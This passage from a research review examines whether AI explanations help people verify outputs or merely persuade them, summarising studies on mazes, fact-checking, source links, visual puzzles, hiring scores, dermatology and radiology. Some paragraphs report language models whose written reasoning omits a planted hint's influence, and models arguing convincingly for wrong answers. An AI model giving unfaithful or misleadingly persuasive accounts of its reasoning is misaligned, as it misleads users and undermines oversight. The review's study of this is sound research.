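The life-support simulation only partly fits this. Students tended to skip the checks that took real effort, as a high C predicts. But a longer run of correct diagnoses, which should have lowered p, did not make them more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

The rule may also explain why money mattered in the mazes but made little difference in the film-trivia experiments. A maze solver who wants to be right can always put in more work. The trivia players had no easy way to check an answer they didn't know, so q was close to zero, and raising L has little effect when q is that low.

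The rule leaves out several things. People often check, or don't, out of habit. They can misjudge p, for example because a persuasive explanation makes a wrong answer look safe. They can also overestimate q, like the students who opened the right readings but didn't take in what they showed. And L is the loss the checker feels. When a reviewer wrongly approved a fraud flag in the Dutch benefits scandal, the family bore most of the loss. A reviewer who counts only their own loss has little reason to make even a check that takes very little effort.

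### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together make better decisions than either would alone. A year after the maze experiments, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argued more generally that an explanation contributes to complementary performance only as far as it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation.

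Finding a path through a maze can take a long search, but once the path is drawn, a person can check it just by following the line and looking for walls. A list of feature weights doesn't make an output easier to check in this way. If a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend and reports that age and prior arrests counted most, a judge learns what the system used but still can't tell whether the prediction is right.

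Explanations in the same format can differ in how much they help a reader check an output. Fok and Weld give two examples that both highlight text. In the first, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted article that says so, so the reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. In the second, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlighted words will think the wrong answer is well supported.

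Even a good explanation may let a person confirm an answer but not rule it out. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another path may lead to the same exit. A person who rejects the answer because of the bad path may therefore reject a right answer, and still has to solve the maze. What the explanation has to show also depends on the question. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one exit proves very little, and Fok and Weld suggest that the AI would have to show the shortest path to each. The same presumably applies when an AI agent recommends the cheapest supplier, because a buyer needs to see the other suppliers' prices too to check that claim.

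Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier studies:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Person and AI together beat both alone |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3, but they also did so with only a recommendation and a confidence score |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so when the studies' results were already public. In some of the unsuccessful studies, the AI was much more accurate than the people, which makes it hard for a person to improve on its answers with any explanation. The five successes also covered only two kinds of task, question answering in four and the maze task in the fifth.

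Some tasks have no quick check, since nobody can verify today whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay. The 24 results without verification include several on reoffending, lending and income, and the explanations in them produced no complementary performance, as the argument predicts. But an explanation can still help a person who can't use it to verify the output. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation sometimes exposes a fatal flaw, as when a system that looks for lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung. They think such cases are rare, because systems often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible.

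In these tasks it is also unclear what good reliance is. For example, an AI might predict that two loan applicants with identical files will both repay, but one defaults. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, a loan officer should have accepted one recommendation and rejected the other, although nothing distinguished them. Fok and Weld propose judging the person's strategy rather than the outcome, so that relying appropriately means following whichever is more likely to be right in that kind of case, the human or the AI. They compare this to an experienced photographer who trusts a camera's automatic exposure except in snow, where it often fails. Knowing when the camera fails helps the photographer, and this requires transparency about the camera's reliability, which no explanation of a single exposure would provide.

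Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, whether a person can use an explanation to check the answer matters more than whether the explanation is faithful. A justification that differs from how the system reached its answer is still useful if a reader can verify it. A complete list of a large model's weights would be faithful, but nobody could use it to check a result. Over many decisions, however, people also learn what a system is good at, and Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that unfaithful explanations can hide the ways a model fails.

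### Evidence compared with explanations

If verification is what matters, showing people the evidence should help at least as much as explaining the verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants both evidence and explanations. Each person assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites, for example that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. An AI judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to see the two documents behind each verdict, then had to choose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

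All three groups saw the AI's verdict and its level of certainty. One group also got a written explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third got no explanation.

| Group | Used the verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Verdict explained | 76% | 39% | 57% |
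| Uncertainty explained | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdict. These averages give a d′ of about 1.0 in all three groups, compared with about 0.1 for the students who steered simulated ships. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the AI's verdict in 41%. Those who had a written explanation used that explanation in about 60%.

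People who had an explanation read less but chose about as well. The explanation may have shown them where to look, so that one document was enough. But with only about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest increase in how often people relied on wrong verdicts.

The study also can't show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. And participants could choose "do more research" without having to do any. In a real newsroom, where the research would take time, people might well accept more of the wrong verdicts.

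Evidence that is easy to open can still be hard to assess. Many participants complained that the researchers had removed the names of the documents' sources. Some tried to judge a document's reliability from its style, and took statistics as a good sign.

### Links to sources

Most chatbots link to their evidence and leave users to open the links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such links with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no style factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The last two columns of the table give the sensitivity (d′) and the reluctance to object (c), calculated from the averages.

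| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The negative values arise because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, and mainly made people more reluctant to object. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, but people who had links without an explanation still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

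Some explanations helped people catch errors because the explanations contradicted themselves. One explanation from Theta included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also listed Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. A reader can check that claim with simple arithmetic, without looking anything up. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained such a contradiction, compared with 83% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

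Participants clicked at least one link in 22% to 28% of the cases where they had the chance, and 189 of the 308 never clicked any. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked also spent about a minute longer on each question. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain all of the difference in accuracy. The low rate of clicking is unsurprising, since participants received the same $3.75 however many questions they got right.

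In everyday use, people open sources even less often. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed web browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI-written summary above the search results, people clicked on a source cited in it in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one. The 1% figure may understate how often people check important answers, because many of these searches may have been too trivial to be worth checking and the researchers counted only clicks on the first three sources cited.

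In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of responses from nine chatbots, but didn't mention the references. Students clicked on only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, and those got the most attention of any chatbot's. They were still satisfied with most of the chatbots, usually rating them above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but the students mostly went by how plausible an answer seemed, even though they had been told to assess its accuracy.

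People describe their own habits more favourably. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US users, most of whom said they verify AI responses at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting sources. In separate interviews, eight users valued sources but mentioned the effort of checking them. Some said they would use a chatbot's stated confidence to decide how much to check, but one took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

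According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), only 1% to 2% of the citations in chatbots' web-search answers are made up. But a real page may not support the claim it is cited for, and a user has to read the page to find out. An answer with eight links therefore takes longer to check than an answer with one, even though it may look better supported.

Putting the evidence next to the answer seems to help people check it. In the fact-checking experiment, where the documents opened in the same window, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants may also have opened the documents so often because they were explicitly asked to decide whether to rely on the AI and had only two documents to read for each claim.

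## How an explanation can persuade without informing

An explanation can make people more willing to accept an output without helping them check it. Working out whether a system's reason for its answer is a good one takes effort, so people probably go by things that are easier to see, such as fluent writing, plenty of detail or a technical look. They then likely become more confident in the answer and stop looking for evidence against it.

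In the first of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the rise in confidence. They asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or an image heat map. They could change their answer each time.

| Stage | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
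|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy. The rise in confidence was small, and some of it may have come from the extra time on the puzzle, because the explanation always came last. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most of them would probably have done better by deferring to it more.

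Explanations can also make people feel that they understand an algorithm better. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) showed some participants bar charts that explained an algorithm's scores. They rated their understanding of it at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 among those who saw no charts, but they were no better at noticing wrong scores. In the fact-checking experiment, people read fewer of the documents when they had an explanation but chose about as well, so stopping the search for evidence early does not always do harm.

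None of these experiments followed the whole process from the wording of a reason to a missed error, so the order of the steps is partly a guess. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), researchers who study persuasive explanations mostly measure how persuasive people find them, and seldom vary the persuasiveness to see how it affects decisions.

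### Agreement with right and wrong answers

A persuasive explanation can look like a helpful one if the AI is much better at the task than the person. In one early experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Even a meaningless explanation would have raised people's accuracy if it made them agree with this AI more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem in the other experiments it compared, where explanations had improved people's decisions but the AI would have done better alone.

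The researchers therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Crowd workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. Some workers saw its answer and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most, and for LSAT questions it was a short written argument.

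With the confidence score alone, people and the AI together did better than either did separately on all three tasks. Adding explanations did not improve on this. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% with highlights as well. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. This raised their accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong, which the overall average doesn't show.

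The LSAT explanations show how easily an explanation can persuade without informing. No AI at the time could write usable ones, so one of the researchers wrote them, arguing for every wrong answer in the same tone as for the right one. A reader who accepts an answer because a sensible argument supports it would have had a reason to accept any of the four.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence against the AI's answer when its confidence was low. For example, the AI wrongly called one book review positive, with 62.7% confidence, and highlighted the review's most positive and most negative sentences. People agreed with the AI less often in such cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly overall. On an LSAT question, someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one among the other three.

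More recent studies have found similar patterns. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study in which people screened real submissions to a social impact challenge run through MIT Solve. An AI's recommendations improved their decisions, but adding written explanations made them follow the recommendations more often without improving their decisions. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a study of 257 medical students, explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong.

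### Written explanations and stated probabilities

If written explanations mainly persuade, a plain statement of how likely each answer is might be a better guide. Cohen and colleagues compared the two in their second experiment, using the same kind of puzzle. They divided 100 people into five groups. One group worked without AI, and each of the other four saw a different version of the AI's output, which was the answer by itself or the answer with a written explanation, a heat map, or a probability for each possible answer. Each person attempted ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four.

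People who had a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. They also agreed with more of its right answers, 84.2% compared with 75.8%. This looks like persuasion, but there are several reasons to doubt it:

- With 20 people in each group, the percentages amount to about 13 corrections out of 80 and 30 out of 80. The difference in corrections across the four groups with AI help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).
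- The answers came from different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied those with written explanations, and a model called DCNet supplied those with probabilities, so one AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot.
- A correction counted only if the person then chose the right answer. People working alone solved just 24.6% of the puzzles, so some may have rejected the AI's answer and replaced it with another wrong one.

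The groups with AI help also did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

The third experiment had the opposite result. Eighty people answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again wrong on four of them.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
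| Explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the AI's written explanations helped people both to accept its right answers and to correct its wrong ones. Only this group did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. The group's advantage in accuracy was statistically significant, but it is less clear whether its advantage in corrections was, because the paper gives the same test result for both measures, which is probably a copying error. Even this group failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

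An early version of the paper presented the results as a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations make people more confident and more reliant without improving their decisions. A revised version drops that title and concludes that no single kind of support works for every task. The revised conclusion fits the evidence better, since the LSAT results contradict the general claim that written explanations only persuade.

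The early version also suggests why the tasks differed. An LSAT question is an argument in words, so a reader can follow a written explanation step by step and look for the flaw. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn each sentence of the explanation back into shapes and positions. The maze experiments showed a similar difference between a drawn path and a list of directions.

For the puzzles, the probabilities were a fairly good guide to whether the AI was right, but on the LSAT the AI often gave its chosen answer a very high probability even when it was wrong. People did not fully use the probabilities even on the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues tested a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer to a puzzle whenever its top choice was much more probable than its second, and kept the person's answer otherwise. The rule would have achieved 69.5% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for people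 shown the same probabilities. The researchers devised this test after the experiment, so the rule might do less well on new puzzles.

### Faith in bare numbers

Numbers, like words, can persuade people. In the puzzle experiment, people who saw probabilities rated their trust in the AI at 4.54 out of 5 on average, the highest among the groups that received more than the AI's answer, although the differences in trust were not significant. Those probabilities had a clear meaning, but *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) tested numbers that most people could not interpret.

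In one study, participants with and without a background in AI watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots took the same steps but described them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only announced each action, and the third displayed the numbers it used to choose its actions. These numbers, called Q-values, estimate how useful each possible action is. They show that the robot rated one action above another, but not which features of the boulders or lava led to that rating.

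Both groups read more into these numbers than was justified. People with a background in AI were more inclined to overtrust them, so technical training does not stop people from being swayed by technical-looking explanations and may even make them easier to sway. However, Ehsan and colleagues measured what people thought of robots that made no mistakes, so the experiment does not show that Q-values would have stopped anyone from objecting to a mistake.

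People can also draw different conclusions from a number even when its meaning is clear. Ehsan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which business analysts judged an AI system's overall quality by its accuracy score, while data scientists examined the score for signs of the types of error the system made. The same score might reassure an analyst but prompt a data scientist to ask more questions.

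### Wrong reasons and wrong answers

Explanations can be faulty in ways that look alike to the reader but affect a challenge differently. Suppose a hiring tool rates an applicant as unsuitable and gives poor English as the reason. The rating may be right even though her English is excellent, if she lacks a required qualification, for example. The rating may be wrong even though the reason sounds plausible. Or her English may be poor, but the tool rated her low because of her address.

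A wrong reason for a right answer can make people reject the answer, or teach them something false. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 136 people identified birds with AI help. Explanations that did not fit the picture made them less accurate, especially if they knew little about birds. In a later experiment on architectural styles, people who had received incorrect explanations also did worse when they then worked without the AI. They had apparently learned the wrong features to look for, even when the AI's answer was right.

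*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) found clear signs of underreliance. The researchers asked four groups of about 40 people each yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a system that was right on 16 of 20 questions, shown alone, with its own explanations, or with explanations taken from other questions. The explanations marked parts of the video and listed the actions and objects the system had detected there.

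With the system's own explanations, people were faster and made fewer errors than with its answers alone. With the mismatched explanations, they were also faster, but made more errors than with answers alone or with no AI. People who saw the mismatched explanations agreed with the system less often, although its answers were the same. This is the opposite of automation bias. They seem to have taken the bad explanations as a sign that the system was bad, and quickly rejected answers that were mostly right. Speed therefore doesn't reliably show whether an explanation has helped someone decide.

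People are more likely to over-rely on a wrong answer when it comes with a plausible reason, and language models can easily produce such reasons. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that models asked to explain a wrong answer often did so convincingly, for example by changing what the question was about or by selecting only the details that favoured the answer. The people who rated these explanations often disagreed with one another, so it's hard to say exactly how convincing the explanations were.

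In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, people could have used the explanations to discover the algorithm's errors. The 218 participants rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. For each applicant, they saw a CV and the algorithm's suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how work experience, education, final grade, office software skills and English skills had affected the score.

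When the score was too low, the bars in the chart were too low as well. One chart showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage and her English as a weakness, but the CV on the same page listed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers expected participants to compare the two and realise the score was wrong. Instead, participants with a chart stayed closer to the wrong scores than those without one. When the score was accurate, the chart made no significant difference.

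The effect was small (a correlation of −0.17 between having a chart and moving away from a wrong score), and it came from an unplanned, exploratory analysis. With or without charts, participants moved further from wrong scores than from accurate ones, so they noticed some difference between the two. Still, the result weakens the idea that people will check an explanation if checking is easy. The charts may have reassured people just by being there, or drawn their attention to reasons for a low score. About 40% of participants said they had experience as recruiters, but taking this into account did not change the results.

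### Explanations that leave out what mattered

An explanation can be true and convincing but leave out what produced the output. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that this problem is built into explanations made after the fact, where a simpler model describes a complex one. If the simpler model matched the complex one completely, people could use it instead. Otherwise, the explanation is unfaithful in some respect, and readers often can't tell which.

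This shows that such explanations are incomplete, but they can still be useful. A true statement that nationality raised an applicant's fraud score would give a reviewer a good reason to object, even if it left out most of what a complex model calculated. An omission matters for a challenge only if the reviewer would have objected to what was left out.

Researchers can test for such omissions in language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) applies one such test to 12 models. The model answers a question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If it switches to the suggested answer, the researchers count the hint as an influence and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. The faithfulness rate is then

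faithfulness rate = (answers changed by the hint where the reasoning mentions it) / (all answers changed by the hint)

If a hint changed 200 answers and the reasoning mentioned it in 120 cases, the rate would be 0.6. In the other 80 cases, a reader would see an argument for the answer and no sign of the hint. A rate of 1 would mean that the model always disclosed the hint, but would not show that the rest of the reasoning was faithful, because the test covers only the influence the researchers planted. Readers also cannot judge faithfulness by length. *Lie to Me* cites earlier evidence that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer than faithful reasoning.

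How much this matters depends on what a person wants to challenge. Fok and Weld argue that someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right can use reasoning that is unfaithful but checkable. But someone who wants to know whether a decision was fair needs to know what influenced it. Suppose a benefits system flags a family because of their nationality, but the written reason is a difference between two income figures. A reviewer who checks the figures will find that they differ and probably approve the flag. If the family then explains the difference, the reviewer may expect the flag to disappear, even though the system is still flagging them for their nationality.

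This kind of omission is hard to detect in a single case because nothing in the explanation is false. To find it, a reviewer has to change one input at a time and see whether the output changes, or compare the system's decisions for many people, and they can't do either if they only see one finished case at a time.

### When a bad explanation exposes a bad answer

Despite these problems, a visibly bad explanation can warn people that the AI is wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people about five percentage points more accurate on the book reviews that the AI got wrong. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, so the highlighted words may have looked unconvincing. The researchers also suggest that obvious mistakes taught people to rely on the AI less. In the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, people were less likely to accept wrong answers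 if the explanations contradicted themselves.

A bad explanation is useful evidence against an answer only if bad explanations accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds that the answer is wrong, given a bad explanation = odds beforehand × P(bad explanation | wrong answer) / P(bad explanation | right answer)

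Suppose that 20% of a system's answers are wrong, so the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 4. If 60% of its wrong answers come with a visibly bad explanation, but only 10% of its right ones do, a wrong answer is 6 times as likely as a right one to have a bad explanation. After seeing a bad explanation, a reader should put the odds at 6 to 4, or a 60% chance that the answer is wrong. A reader could also reasonably find a good explanation from this system reassuring, since only 10% of the answers with good explanations are wrong.

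If right and wrong answers come with bad explanations equally often, the ratio is 1 and the chance of an error stays at 20%. This happened to the people who saw mismatched explanations of cooking videos. All of their explanations came from other questions, so they couldn't tell from a bad one whether a particular answer was wrong. A similar problem arises with a language model that can argue equally well for any answer. All of its explanations look good, so a good one is no evidence that the answer is right.

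The reader also has to notice the flaw. In the job-applicant experiment, the bars contradicted the CV only when the score was wrong, so a contradiction was nearly perfect evidence of an error. But people had to compare the bars with the CV to see it. In the maze experiment where the AI's path turned blue after crossing a wall, people could see the flaw without comparing anything, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.

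## Explanations in medical work

Most people in the experiments on persuasive explanations were not experts in the task. Physicians can compare an explanation with past cases and with what a disease usually looks like, so their training might help them use explanations to catch errors. Experiments with clinicians have mixed results, partly because it is unclear in some experiments whether a physician was misled or never knew the right answer.

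### Wrong advice without explanations

Medical training alone does not stop people from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

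| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a clear difference only when the advice was wrong. In those cases, even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly.

We can't tell from these figures how often AI misleads radiologists at work. No patient depended on the ratings, and Sánchez notes that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

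In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 7% of estimates. This looks like a much smaller effect, but the total used to calculate the 7% includes estimates where the AI was right, and the pathologists had made their own estimates before seeing the AI's.

A system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Explaining each prompt would not have helped with these cancers, because the AI gave no prompts for them.

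Teaching physicians about AI does not fully protect them from its errors. In one trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model available. For one group, the model's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered advice. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

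Physicians can also make too little use of good advice. In a trial with 50 physicians, the median score on complex cases was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that physicians can quickly inspect a spot that an AI marks on a scan, but have to redo much of the diagnostic reasoning to check a diagnosis. The trial didn't test this, but its results fit the idea that people use AI better when its answers are easy to check.

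### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on lay people and physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers the published version, and the main figures it reports match those in the 2025 version.

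In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. All participants saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows the change in their accuracy with the AI's help, in percentage points.

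| What came with the answer and confidence | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They did more harm than the bare answer, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.035), but the four groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

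The overall figures depend on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a share *a* of cases,

change in accuracy = a × (gain when right) − (1 − a) × (loss when wrong)

With *a* at 10/12, this gives about 7.6 points for written explanations and 4.7 for the bare answer, which matches the table apart from rounding. If the gains and losses stayed the same with a less accurate AI, written explanations would produce higher overall accuracy than the bare answer whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, where 4.8 × *a* equals 6.5 × (1 − *a*). A developer who compared designs only by overall accuracy would therefore choose written explanations, even though people given them did worst when the AI was wrong.

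The calculation also treats all mistakes as equal, although missing a melanoma is much worse than sending someone to a doctor about a harmless mole. Most of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles.

Without AI, people were right about 70% of the time, so they could lose 70 points of accuracy but gain only 30. The larger losses in the table therefore don't show that wrong answers persuaded people more easily. If people working alone were equally accurate on the images the AI got right and the images it got wrong, written explanations produced about 44% of the possible gain and 30% of the possible loss. People may therefore have had some ability to tell good advice from bad, even with the most persuasive explanations.

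An example from the experiment shows why that ability was limited. The AI classified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the written explanation was that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign. Xu and colleagues report that the language model rarely invented signs but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay person could look at the mole and agree that it was uneven without knowing that harmless moles can be uneven too.

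The language model wrote its explanations to fit the AI's answer, so they supported melanoma whenever the AI diagnosed melanoma. The similar images were also one-sided, because they all shared the AI's diagnosis. To check whether a mole was harmless, someone would have needed to see unusual harmless moles as well.

Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right, written explanations had the clearest advantage among low-rated explanations, raising accuracy by about 12 points more than heat maps and nine points more than similar images. Lay people apparently could not tell poor written explanations from good ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious explanations might mislead people less.

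### Physicians and harder skin diagnoses

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice had a harder task. They had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with no patient history or physical examination. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. The AI's help raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. Physicians who saw only the AI's answer and confidence improved most, by 25.8 points, and those who also saw a written explanation improved least, by 17.7. This difference was not significant (p = 0.268), so it does not show that written explanations made the AI's help less useful, but there is also no sign that they made it more useful.

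Wrong answers from the AI hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and can check the AI's answer against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

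This may be right, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it, because physicians who are right only 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed the AI with no change in accuracy. To measure resistance, the researchers would have to report how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis. An earlier study of 50 general practitioners suggests caution, because only 10% of them correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem.

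Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which removes the difference in difficulty between the two experiments. They counted participants as "deferential" if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the deferential share was about seven percentage points higher among students than physicians. It was also higher among people with less expertise in skin disease.

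This measure mixes trust in the AI with lack of knowledge. A physician who ignores the AI completely and is right 11.5% of the time has about a 78% chance of getting two cases wrong (0.885 × 0.885), so if the AI errs on both, this physician will probably count as deferential. The students may have trusted the AI more, or they may have known less about skin disease. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw the AI (65.8% compared with 72.5%), since people who know less are more likely to get the difficult cases wrong with or without advice.

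The benefit for physicians' confidence was clearer. Confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.49 among physicians who received written explanations, compared with 0.08 among those without AI, and the physicians' confidence still matched their accuracy when the AI was wrong. For lay people, written explanations made this match worse when the AI was wrong. A better match could be useful in a clinic, because a physician who knows that a diagnosis is doubtful can order a test or refer the patient to a dermatologist.

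### Seeing the AI's answer first

Both skin experiments also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Some decided alone and then saw it. Others saw it from the start, made a decision, and then reconsidered after the researchers hid the AI's answer.

Xu and colleagues say in their summary that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, but their detailed results are less clear. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, differing by 0.5 points among lay people and two points among physicians. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 points, but the increase was not significant after adjustment.

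Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in the group with written explanations. The experiment divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of explanation and order. Each combination had about 19 people, so the increase amounts to roughly four physicians. Columbia DBMI's account presents it as a weak point in physicians' resistance to error. That warning is plausible, but the evidence for requiring physicians to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's would be stronger if the study had included more physicians and had distinguished those who deferred to the AI from those who didn't know the answer.

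### Written explanations for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) studied 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of experience. They were much better able to judge their cases than the physicians in the skin experiment were. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and wrote the diagnosis in their own words.

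One group had no AI, and the other groups saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The short format gave a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The list format gave five possible diagnoses, starting with the most likely, and briefly justified each one. The step-by-step format gave one diagnosis and the reasoning that led to it.

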